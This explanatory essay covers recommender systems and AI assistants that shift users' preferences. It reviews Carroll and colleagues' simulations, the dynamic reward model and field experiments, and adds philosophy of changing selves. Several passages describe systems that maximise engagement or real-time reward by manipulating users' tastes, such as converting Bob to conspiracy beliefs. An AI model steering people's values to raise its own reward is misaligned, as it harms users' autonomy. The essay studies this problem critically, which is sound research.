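Here *u* is the user's current taste and *x* is the chosen item. Both are two-dimensional vectors of length 1, so they differ only in direction, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. An item pointing the same way as the user's taste scores 1, one at right angles scores 0, and one pointing the opposite way scores −1.

At each step the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one. The probability of picking an item is proportional to

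(its share of the mix) × e^(β × engagement)

where β measures how reliably the user picks what suits them. If half the mix matches a user's taste exactly and half is at right angles to it, a user with a β of 1 picks a matching item 73% of the time, and one with a β of 4 does so 98% of the time. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the taste itself, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. People whose tastes lie near 270° are therefore the easiest to satisfy. All the simulated users started at around 130°.

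The simulated users' tastes then changed according to rules adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Under these rules, users expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in their current feed, and they tend to develop tastes that those feeds would satisfy. For example, someone who expects television to show only football has some reason to become a football fan.

A real platform would not know these rules, so the researchers trained a neural network to use records of what users saw and chose to work out how tastes change. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and trained the network on three-quarters of them. The network estimates a user's next preferences, the choice formula turns this estimate into a predicted choice, and training reduces the gap between predicted and actual choices. On the remaining histories, the network predicted tastes almost as well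 as a calculation that used the true rules. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers drew a likely choice from the network, added it to the user's history as if it had happened, got the next mix from the new recommender and repeated the process.

It did so using the choice formula, which the researchers supplied. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof suggests that choices do not reveal preferences without some such assumption. Carroll and colleagues got similar accuracy with a somewhat wrong formula, but worse results with a more seriously wrong one. Real people may not follow any formula based on current taste alone. In an experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants adjusted their behaviour to what they believed the algorithm would learn from it. One group, whose instructions concerned likes, pressed "like" or "dislike" 2.9 more times on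 average than a control group. Some of those presses were presumably attempts to shape the later feed, and the formula would wrongly treat them as expressions of taste.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues list a few changes in a person that they are prepared to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat large departures from these as suspect. They do not try to define a good change. The approach is deliberately cautious, and they accept that it will penalise some harmless recommenders.

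The researchers use two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as a departure. They call this "very crude", since people's tastes change anyway. The second is the user's "natural" preference shifts, ideally the changes a person would undergo if they could see and digest all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. Nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers substitute someone who receives a random feed.

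The distance from a safe shift depends on the items the user actually chose. It is their value to the user as they are now, minus their value to the same user with the safe tastes, added up over time. The system maximises engagement minus a multiple of each distance. Both distances contain current engagement, so the whole expression simplifies to a weighted sum. At each step, the recommender tries to maximise the expected value of

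u(now) · x + a × u(initial) · x + b × u(natural) · x

Three versions of the user score each chosen item: the user as they are now, as they were when they first arrived, and as they would have become with a random feed. The designers set the weights *a* and *b*, which were both 1 in the experiment.

Suppose a user started at 130° and would have drifted to 80° with a random feed. If the recommender has moved the user to 270° and they choose an item there, the present self values it at 1, the initial self at −0.77 and the natural self at −0.98, for a total of −0.75. If the user has moved only to 105° and chooses an item there, the total is about 2.8. The formula penalises a change of taste only if the user ends up with things that the initial and natural selves would value less.

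### What happened to the simulated users

The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated trajectories, with the true rules of the simulation used for both training and scoring.

| Value of chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-run, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
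| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| All three added together | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Each score is a sum of cosines over ten steps, so it can range from −10 to 10. It does not measure minutes, clicks or happiness. A user would score 7.49 if every item were a little over 40° from their taste, and 5.28 if every item were about 58° from it. A score near zero, such as −0.08, means that on average the chosen items neither matched nor opposed the user's original taste.

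Without a penalty, the long-run recommender moved users' tastes far from where they began and bunched them in one region of the circle. The short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. With a random feed, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted mostly towards 80°. With the penalty, the long-run recommender kept users' tastes much closer to both baselines.

Carroll and colleagues report "slightly lower engagement" under the penalty, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is almost 30%. The gap is smaller when compared with the unpenalised short-sighted system, which scored 5.71 on engagement and did far worse by both baselines. The penalised long-run recommender also scored higher by users' initial preferences than by their current ones (6.21 against 5.28).

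The increase in the combined score, from 6.33 to 16.05, mainly confirms that the training worked, because the researchers trained the penalised recommender to maximise that sum. Whether the users were better off depends on whether the baselines are good.

The researchers also repeated the training and scoring with the neural network's estimates in place of the true rules, as a platform would have to. The estimates ranked the recommenders in the right order. A penalised recommender trained this way still achieved a true combined score of 15.52, close to its estimated score of 15.15. But the estimated score for the unpenalised recommender trained the same way, which was the system that most needed catching, was 7.17, more than double its true score of 3.36. A platform could perhaps use such estimates to choose between two designs, but not to decide whether a single design is safe.

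Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a system would benefit from manipulating preferences. The high β at 270° rewarded any system that could move users there, and real platforms may have no such point, or several. The simulated users also had to choose something at every step and could never leave.

### Evidence from real feeds

No published trial seems to have run the penalised recommender on real people, but field experiments have tested some of its assumptions, including whether feeds change people much. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) manipulated video recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants and found limited effects. *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, reports that people watched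 for an average of 23 minutes, which is hardly long enough to test for gradual change.

A longer experiment did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a newest-first feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had previously used the newest-first feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions in a conservative direction. It made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not change detectably. These results concern political opinions rather than tastes in content, but the switch also made users 3.7 points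 more likely to follow conservative accounts, which is closer to a taste.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. This makes it hard to observe natural preferences by turning the recommender off, since users have already been exposed to it. Carroll and colleagues anticipated this problem and trained another network to estimate a user's initial preferences from later behaviour, then simulate a different history from that point. Even in the simulation, its forecasts of how tastes would have developed under a random feed were somewhat less accurate than the main network's forecasts.

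### A random feed is not a neutral world

A random feed removes the recommender's choices, but what it shows still depends on what people upload. If half of all new posts were about cricket, the "natural" user would spend half their time on cricket. Researchers who measure how far algorithms amplify content have run into the same problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* says it is unclear what a neutral baseline would be. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* lists newest-first feeds, random feeds and earlier versions of the recommender as possible baselines, but says none is universally neutral.

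In the simulation, the random feed led users towards 80° because the researchers had put a peak there. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with a random feed on a real video platform in India. For most of 2023, the experiment replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million randomly chosen users with random posts, and left another 6 million users' feeds alone. The analysis covers some 232,000 active Hindi-language users from both groups and focuses on toxic posts, particularly attacks on India's Muslim minority.

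On average, people with the random feed viewed 27% fewer toxic posts in a month. For those who had previously seen the most, the number fell by 49%. But those who had seen the fewest now saw about 13 a month instead of 10. By the "natural" standard, a recommender that showed these users fewer toxic posts than the random feed did would be interfering with their development.

The platform's software works from a numerical profile of each user's tastes, so engineers had to choose how to randomise those profiles. They gave each treated user a random profile drawn from a region around the average one. The resulting feed was closer to an average user's feed than to one without recommendations.

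People with the random feed also spent 35% less time on the platform, and those it affected most reported spending more time on other apps, so their tastes would have kept developing under another company's recommender. In a later survey that could have detected a gap of five percentage points, Kalra found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups. The random feed may therefore not have shifted political attitudes much.

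The random baseline is a poor description of how people ought to develop, but it is still useful for flagging possible problems. If a new recommender changes people much more than a random feed does, or changes them in the opposite direction, its designers have good reason to find out why.

### Penalising changes the user wants

A penalty on change also falls on growth. Suppose a pop listener would like to learn to love opera, and put pop at 0° on the circle and opera at 90°. Suppose also that a random feed would have taken the listener to 30°. With both weights at 1, the scores for a single step are:

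| Outcome | Present self | Initial self | Natural self | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still likes pop and hears pop | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 2.87 |
| Has come to love opera and hears opera | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The recommender would keep the listener on pop. The formula would give the same totals if the listener had never wanted to like opera and the feed had worn them down, because it does not distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static, and they present the weighted sum as a hedge. Smaller weights would make the system less rigid but also more likely to allow unwelcome changes.

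Ashton and Franklin (2022) made this objection in the same year, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They call the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but find the execution lacking. Some users welcome the changes that a recommender causes in them, and Ashton and Franklin think the only way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones is to learn users' second-order desires. "Causal analysis alone won't cut it", they write, because knowing that the feed caused a change doesn't show whether the user minds it. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and feels left out of a whole cuisine. A recommender that respected this person's current taste would hide mushroom recipes and trap them in a preference they want to lose.

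The objection is right about what the penalty cannot distinguish, but the framework doesn't have to be abandoned. A designer could treat a change the user has asked for as one more safe shift. For the listener who wants to love opera, replacing the initial self in the formula with the self they want to become gives opera 2.5 and pop 1.87, so the recommender would help them change. Adding the wanted self as a fourth judge with equal weight leaves pop ahead, by 2.87 to 2.5. Somebody still has to decide how much the user's aspiration counts. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) warn that a weak second-order desire should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, so a listener who adores pop and faintly wishes they liked opera should probably keep most of their pop recommendations.

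Ashton and Franklin suggest finding out what users want by asking for their consent before a recommendation that would change them, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The comparison is imperfect because watching a film is a single decision, whereas a feed changes people through hundreds of posts, few of which would merit a warning. A forecast of how several months of a feed tend to change people would be more useful. Ashton and Franklin also suggest showing users the tastes the system has inferred. If it has inferred that someone loves 1970s musicals and the person disagrees, it could treat the viewing as an anomaly.

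Users might also limit the changes themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who know that content influences them and so consume less of it. Their mathematical analysis and simulations show that such users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in opinion and still benefit from the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds the influence of a user's social network, and finds conditions under which recommendations eventually stop affecting such a user's opinion directly. Self-limiting suits autonomy better than a penalty set by designers, because users decide which changes are unwanted, but it works only for people who notice the influence. A platform that wants engagement has little reason to help them notice, since they would then consume less.

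### Shifting the second-order desires

If second-order desires are the standard, it matters whether a recommender can change them too, and Ashton and Franklin concede that it might. Someone might watch gambling streams and wish they didn't enjoy them. A system rewarded for matching what people like to what they want to like could recommend fewer gambling streams. It could also recommend interviews with charming professional gamblers until the person stopped feeling guilty. Either would improve the match, so the system would still have an incentive to change users, but it would target their ideals instead of their tastes.

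Ashton and Franklin argue that second-order desires are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. This is plausible for everyday life, but a recommender can try thousands of posts on a person and keep using the kinds that work. Ashton and Franklin leave open how easily it could change people's ideals.

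A designer could remove the incentive by judging the system by the second-order desires that users reported when they joined, since it could not change those reports. But this applies the initial-preferences baseline to second-order desires and has the same fault, because it would hold people like Brown's lawyer to ideals they may later drop. Whether a person's earlier or later values should have authority is a wider question about changing selves.

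Franklin and colleagues add another kind of desire that would help here, a desire about how one's preferences change. The gambling viewer might be content to lose their guilt by reading a good argument that gambling is harmless, but not through months of flattering interviews chosen for their effect. Asking people which ways of changing their preferences they accept is a more promising test than asking only whether they like the result, since the process may have produced the liking. But people can object to a process only if they know it is happening, and when Carroll and colleagues relied on estimates, the errors were largest for the recommender that had changed its users most.

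## Whose judgement counts when a person's values change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the adapted version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then come to dislike the life, so it is hard to say what the assistant should do.

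Derek already wants to be a poet at the cost of his happiness, so the facts about poets' lives may not change his mind. If he were merely misinformed, the assistant could tell him those facts and leave the decision to him. As it is, the assistant should encourage him if it goes by his present values, but not if it goes by the values he would have as a poet.

Frankfurt's test of endorsement doesn't settle whose judgement counts. It relies on second-order desires, which often change along with ordinary ones, so the same question arises about them. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) asks when a person must endorse their desires to count as autonomous. If they must endorse a desire while they have it, an addict who is glad of the craving counts as autonomous. If they must endorse it beforehand, many parents don't count, because they did not endorse in advance the priorities that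 having a child would give them.

### A model with more than one judge

In the decision processes that engineers normally use to train AI systems, one fixed reward function scores everything the system does. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person might be in. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

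- S, the possible states of the outside world;
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, including any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how they evaluate the system's actions;
- A, the actions open to the system;
- T, the probability of each next state of the world and of mind, given the present ones and the system's action;
- R_θ, the score that the person gives to a step when in state of mind θ.

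Any state of mind can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different one. Over H steps, the total according to θ is:

Total(θ) = R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(step H)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy has the highest expected total score when judged from every state of mind the person could reach. Somebody then has to decide which state of mind's scores to use before the model can be used to identify a best policy.

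In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his usual self. Bob's usual self and his conspiracy theorist self score these actions as follows.

| Judge | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a convert | 100 | −100 |

Bob as he is now doesn't want the content even at times when he might have become a believer. The convert wants it always, including for times when he might have stopped believing. Over three steps, the totals are:

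| Policy | By Bob's present values | By the convert's values | By whoever Bob is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show conspiracies | −300 | 300 | 100 |
| Never show them | 30 | −300 | 30 |

The last column shows the real-time reward. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob is not yet a convert, and each later one scores +100. Converting him totals 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. A system that maximises real-time reward will therefore convert Bob over any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues compare this to recommenders that maximise long-run engagement, since each click is counted at its value to the user at the time of the click.

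Adding up the two Bobs' scores assumes that they are on the same scale. A defender of real-time reward needs this assumption to argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob gains by converting. But if present-day Bob knew that someone would add up the scores, he could report −10,000 to outvote the convert, and the convert could exaggerate in return.

Real-time reward can also favour something that every version of the person opposes. In another of the paper's examples, a person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, they give higher scores to both, 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Both versions prefer to be left alone, but leaving them alone for three steps totals 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A platform that raised its satisfaction scores by making its users easier to please would be doing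 much the same.

Judging everything by the person's initial values protects Bob only if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a convert, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifts back to scepticism, it converts him again. Asking him again every year might not help, because the system would have kept him a convert and he would repeat his request. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns Charlie's preferences at the outset, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The recommender penalised for shifting preferences runs a similar risk to the extent that it relies on initial tastes.

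The paper's appendix gives another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates the nudge −100. Once energised, she rates it +100 and wants to be nudged even at times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only these scores can treat them differently.

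One objection is that the scores leave out facts that matter, such as whether Diana ever asked for a trainer and whether the conspiracy content is false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on what the model omits, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant. Designers could at least record whether the person asked to be changed.

### Eight rules for choosing the judge

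Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for what a system should maximise. The table shows what a system would do under each rule over several steps if Bob starts as a sceptic, Diana starts tired and Derek starts with his ambition.

| Rule | Whose values score each step | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Change them | Leave him alone |
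| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Change them | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leave them alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Leave them alone | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, with no effect on their values allowed | Leave them alone | Leave him alone |
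| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave them alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Leave them alone | Leave him alone |

Maximising final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because their earlier values don't count. Such a system would convert Bob even if there were only one step. In Derek's case, it stops encouraging him at the last moment, so that the final judgement comes from an ambitious Derek rather than an unhappy poet. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. A system that maximised her final satisfaction might ease her worries about her health until she enjoyed fast food without guilt.

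People sometimes reason from how they will feel later, as when someone leaves a warm sofa for a run because they will be glad they did. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman to show where this reasoning fails. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one, but that is a poor reason to conceive now.

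Judging outcomes by a person's initial values (initial reward), or by the values they would have had without the assistant (natural shifts), protects Bob. But both approaches would make Derek a poet, which he doesn't want to be. They agree in his case because, without the assistant, he would keep his initial ambition but not act on it.

The constrained rule maximises real-time reward but requires the person's values to develop exactly as they would have without the system. It rules out converting Bob, but also helping a listener learn to love opera sooner than they otherwise would, so a recommender built for growth could hardly operate under it.

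Myopic reward, which trains a system only on immediate results, stops it from planning long-term changes in people but not from tempting them in the short term. In the paper's clickbait example, misleading headlines please readers at first and disillusion them later, so a system that looks one step ahead will use them. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid this, though they may also let a system learn how to make viewing addictive.

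It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. YouTube's 2016 recommender chose videos one at a time, based on each video's predicted effect on the length of the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the best long-run policy for session length.

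Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right state of mind, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Most people would probably be happy if the designer chose sceptical Bob and energised Diana. But the designer is then deciding which self's judgement counts, and a user who disagrees has no say under this rule.

The last rule, ParetoUD, is the paper's own. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would expect the policy to be at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one state of mind without making it worse for another. The rule can permit real changes in a person. For example, suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system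 may persuade Taylor to become either.

This is a strange way to choose a career, because ParetoUD doesn't determine which of the two the system should encourage, and Taylor hasn't been consulted. The rule also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. The convert can block any policy that Bob prefers to doing nothing, although Bob will never become that convert unless the system makes him one. A more persuasive system could bring about more states of mind, each with a veto, so the rule could allow it to do less. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a feed, which has no neutral setting.

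Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. They compared the rules on only a few small examples, which doesn't prove that no better rule exists. The comparison also relies on their own verdicts, which they invite readers to dispute. For instance, they count making Derek a poet as a failure, but someone who thinks achievement matters more than happiness might disagree. They are cautiously optimistic that AI systems can find acceptable trade-offs, since people generally manage to help one another without a theory of whose values count.

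### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices can't be made in the usual way of imagining the outcomes and picking the one you would value most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two kinds of change in such cases. In an epistemic transformation, you learn what something is like when you could not have learned it any other way. In a personal transformation, your core preferences and goals change. Falling in love for the first time can involve both.

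The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates epistemic transformation with durian, a fruit that, according to Paul, people describe as smelling of dead rats. Such descriptions don't tell you what it tastes like or how much you would value the taste. If eating durian could also change what you care about in life, you wouldn't know what you were choosing or what values you would judge it by afterwards.

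Paul's argument undermines one defence of steering people for their own good, which is that they end up better off "as judged by themselves". In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that this test, which comes from Thaler and Sunstein, gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they went. The football fan who came to love poetry might have stayed just as happy with football, so their delight in poetry doesn't justify the change.

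Paul suggests choosing such experiences for the sake of revelation, by deciding whether you want to find out what the experience is like and who you would become. On this view, a recommender could offer someone a way into an unfamiliar art or religion, make clear that it may change them, and leave the choice to them. A forecast that they would be pleased would not justify making the choice for them.

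Revelation is a poor guide to what a recommender should offer, because almost any unfamiliar experience would provide it. Bob would discover something even by becoming a conspiracy theorist. Some philosophers deny that transformative choices are a special problem. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, argues that standard accounts of rational choice can handle cases in which a later event transforms the person. For example, someone who doesn't know whether they would like opera can estimate the chances from how it affected people like them, and a recommender with many users' records could help.

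Chang separates these cases from ones where making the choice changes the person. A recommender can supply events that might change someone, but if making the choice is what changes them, it can't make that choice for them.

### Learning to value something

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) gives a more gradual account of how people acquire values. Thomason explains in a review of the book that, for Callard, people come to value parenthood gradually. In fits and starts, they imagine having children, read about it and watch other people's children, and the decision to become a parent is only one part of this longer change. Callard calls someone an aspirant if they are working to acquire a value they don't yet fully have.

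It is hard to say what reason an aspirant acts on. A woman who keeps going to the opera although it bores her can't be going for the pleasure an opera lover feels, because she doesn't feel it yet. Callard argues that she acts on a proleptic reason, which has two sides. One side appeals to her as she is now, such as admiration for a friend who loves opera. The other is the value of the music, which she grasps only in part and hopes to understand better.

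Callard gives helpers a large role. DemystifySci's *become your future self* quotes a passage in which she calls aspirants "characteristically needy people", because they can see that their own idea of the value is inadequate. A recommender could help by suggesting a short opera before a long one, explaining what to listen for, and treating a bad evening as part of learning instead of a signal to go back to recommending pop.

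But the aspirant has to bring about much of the change themselves. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, Callard rejects the assumption that a person decides to be changed and the change then happens without them. Switching on a "broaden my taste" mode and forgetting about it would therefore not be aspiration, even if it worked. Derek isn't an aspirant either while he does nothing about his ambition. If he wrote a poem and asked for advice, an assistant could respond, but Callard's account gives it little reason to push him into starting. If he started and came to dislike the life, a good teacher would treat that as possible evidence against the ambition, not just as a phase to get through.

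The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* argues that the two sides of Callard's proleptic reason are really two reasons, one the person has and one they don't. It also objects that Callard's aspirants have no desire for what they pursue, only intellectual respect for it. If that is right, the opera-goer is closer to the people in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment who may have given pensions a high "ideal" rating because doing so seemed respectable.

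The more serious problem for a recommender is that Bob could be an aspirant too. He may feel that he has glimpsed something most people miss, know that he doesn't yet understand it, and look for guides who do. A helper can't tell his case from the opera-goer's without an independent view of what is worth valuing, and using such a view means relying on an expert's or a designer's standard, even if the aspirant's effort is voluntary.

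### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and proposes that the present self should decide on behalf of them all. On this view, the value of a possible life is a weighted average of how much each self in that life would value it. Pettigrew applies this to nudges, using the example of two people deciding whether to adopt a child.

| Judge | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
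|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The case of the unhappy parent shows why it isn't enough to ask people both before and after a nudge. This person prefers parenthood at both times, so they would approve of a nudge towards it whenever they were asked. But adopting makes them value their life far less overall, and they would have been better off staying child-free with a slight regret.

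On Pettigrew's test, a nudge is legitimate if the weighted scores favour it both before and after. Suppose the present self gets three-quarters of the weight. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, while remaining child-free scores 120 because their values wouldn't change in that life, so the nudge fails. For the happy parent, adopting scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38, while remaining child-free scores 12. This nudge passes as long as the new parent also gives their present self more weight than their past self.

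Pettigrew used the happy parent as an example of someone a government should not nudge, and objected that Thaler and Sunstein's test allowed the nudge. Pettigrew's own test allows it too, which is an awkward result. The future parent is so enthusiastic that the present self would need about 97% of the weight to block the nudge before adoption.

The same problem arises with Bob. If his present self gets three-quarters of the weight, life as a convert scores (¾ × −100) + (¼ × 100) = −50 and leaving him alone scores 10, so the nudge fails the test. But it would pass if the convert valued his new life at more than 340, so a system could justify converting people by making them fanatical enough. Pettigrew would allow Bob to give no weight to a future self whose values he finds morally abhorrent. That would exclude a convert who hated a minority, but perhaps not one who harmlessly believed that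 the Earth is flat.

The test gives a clearer answer for Derek. Suppose he now values a poet's life at 20 and his present life at 5, but would value the poet's life at −10 once he was living it. With three-quarters of the weight on his present self, becoming a poet scores (¾ × 20) + (¼ × −10) = 12.5, which is more than 5. Once he is a poet, the weights swap and the same life scores (¼ × 20) + (¾ × −10) = −2.5. The assistant should not push him, because the nudge no longer passes the test after he has changed.

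Those weights are invented, and Pettigrew thinks people should set their own, within some limits. They should normally give every self some weight, and perhaps more to a past self whose sacrifices they benefit from. Within those limits, they may favour selves they identify with. Letting people set their own weights respects their autonomy better than a formula with fixed weights would. But a recommender then has to find out what each person's weights are, and many people have never thought about them.

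If someone hasn't set their weights, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only on strong evidence of how they would set them, and accepts that this evidence will usually be statistical. Without that condition, a government could shape its citizens' goals to suit itself. Pettigrew has the same worry about any actor "with very significant power over my life", which describes a large platform fairly well. Platforms know a lot about what people similar to a user watch, but much less about how far that user wants to defer to the person they may become.

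An assistant could tell Derek that it expects him to dislike being a poet and ask whether he still wants encouragement. If he says yes, his consent largely answers the charge of paternalism, but it doesn't show that the choice is fair to the later Derek, who might reasonably want to be able to tell the assistant to stop. Whether an earlier self may bind a later one in this way is also a practical question for systems that take standing instructions.

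## Steering for a good cause, and when it becomes manipulation

Pettigrew's test for a nudge depends on predicting how the nudge will change a person. A platform can get that prediction badly wrong, even when its aim is as uncontroversial as helping people sleep. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps ran a week of bedtime reminders, and the users it selected to receive them spent more of the night watching videos.

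### Bedtime reminders that kept people watching

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the campaign as a randomised experiment. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the campaign. When one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a fixed bonus to the score of every reminder, which made a reminder more likely to reach the feed. The bonus stopped once the user had received one reminder, so the campaign boosted at most one video per user, on an app that shows the average user about 400 a day.

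Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 in a control group. A reminder reached 18.5% of the campaign group and 2.3% of the control group, who could still come across one through the ordinary ranking. During the campaign week, the campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time overall.

Those averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. Among people who received one because of the campaign, Luo and colleagues estimate that night use rose by an amount equal to 93% of the average user's night use. That percentage overstates the change in their own habits, because people who open the app at 3 a.m. already use it at night far more than the average user. The effect is still surprisingly large for one clip of under thirty seconds.

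The bonus ended with the campaign, but the extra viewing continued. The table shows the differences in weekly use between the groups, so its first row does not quite match the daily figures above.

| Week | Night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | no significant difference |

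The reminders may have worked as intended on users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign. Among these users, night use was about 2% lower in the campaign group, though the difference was marginally significant.

### What the recommender may have learned

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign accidentally tested users' tastes. A recommender that underestimates a user's interest in celebrities rarely shows that user any, so it collects little evidence of its error. The reminders showed celebrities to these users. Some of them watched, and the system used their reactions to choose later videos.

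In a simplified version of their model, θ is the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best. The recommender estimates θ as *m* and uses that estimate to set the share it shows. New evidence moves the estimate by *w*(θ − *m*), where *w* is larger for more informative evidence. Changing the feed has a downside, so the system does it only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold.

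Suppose θ is 0.5, *m* is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary viewing, with a *w* of 0.2, moves the estimate by 0.06, which is below the threshold, so the feed stays the same. The campaign, with a *w* of 0.5, moves it by 0.15, so the share of celebrity content rises to 0.35. That is closer to what the user likes, so the user watches more even after the reminders stop.

The composition of the feeds fits this account. Games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks, while books' share was 2.4% lower. Across 38 categories, the largest increases were in those that celebrity fans had seen most before the campaign. Users also became more likely to watch whatever the app recommended, but this increase did not follow the same pattern across categories, which makes it less likely that the clips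 had only advertised celebrities. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking does not control, did not change, so it also seems unlikely that users became more attached to the app in general.

This is good circumstantial evidence, but Luo and colleagues did not observe the recommender's estimates changing, and they can't fully rule out a stronger attachment to the platform as the explanation. The mix of videos may also have changed simply because people stayed up later. If the app serves more games and fewer books at 3 a.m. than at noon, anything that kept people up would shift their daily averages in the same direction. The model also predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates roughly fit this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

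The experiment did not measure sleep or well-being. If Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, users were getting better-suited videos at an hour when many might have preferred to be asleep.

### Recommending the greener of two suitable options

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, studied a kind of steering in which the user seems to have little to lose. They asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel. Participants first selected the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a pool, and ranked them by importance. The recommender then offered four items that matched the same top-ranked features. Two also had a sustainability feature, either greener packaging for coffee or an environmental certificate for hotels. The researchers hid real brands, prices and ratings.

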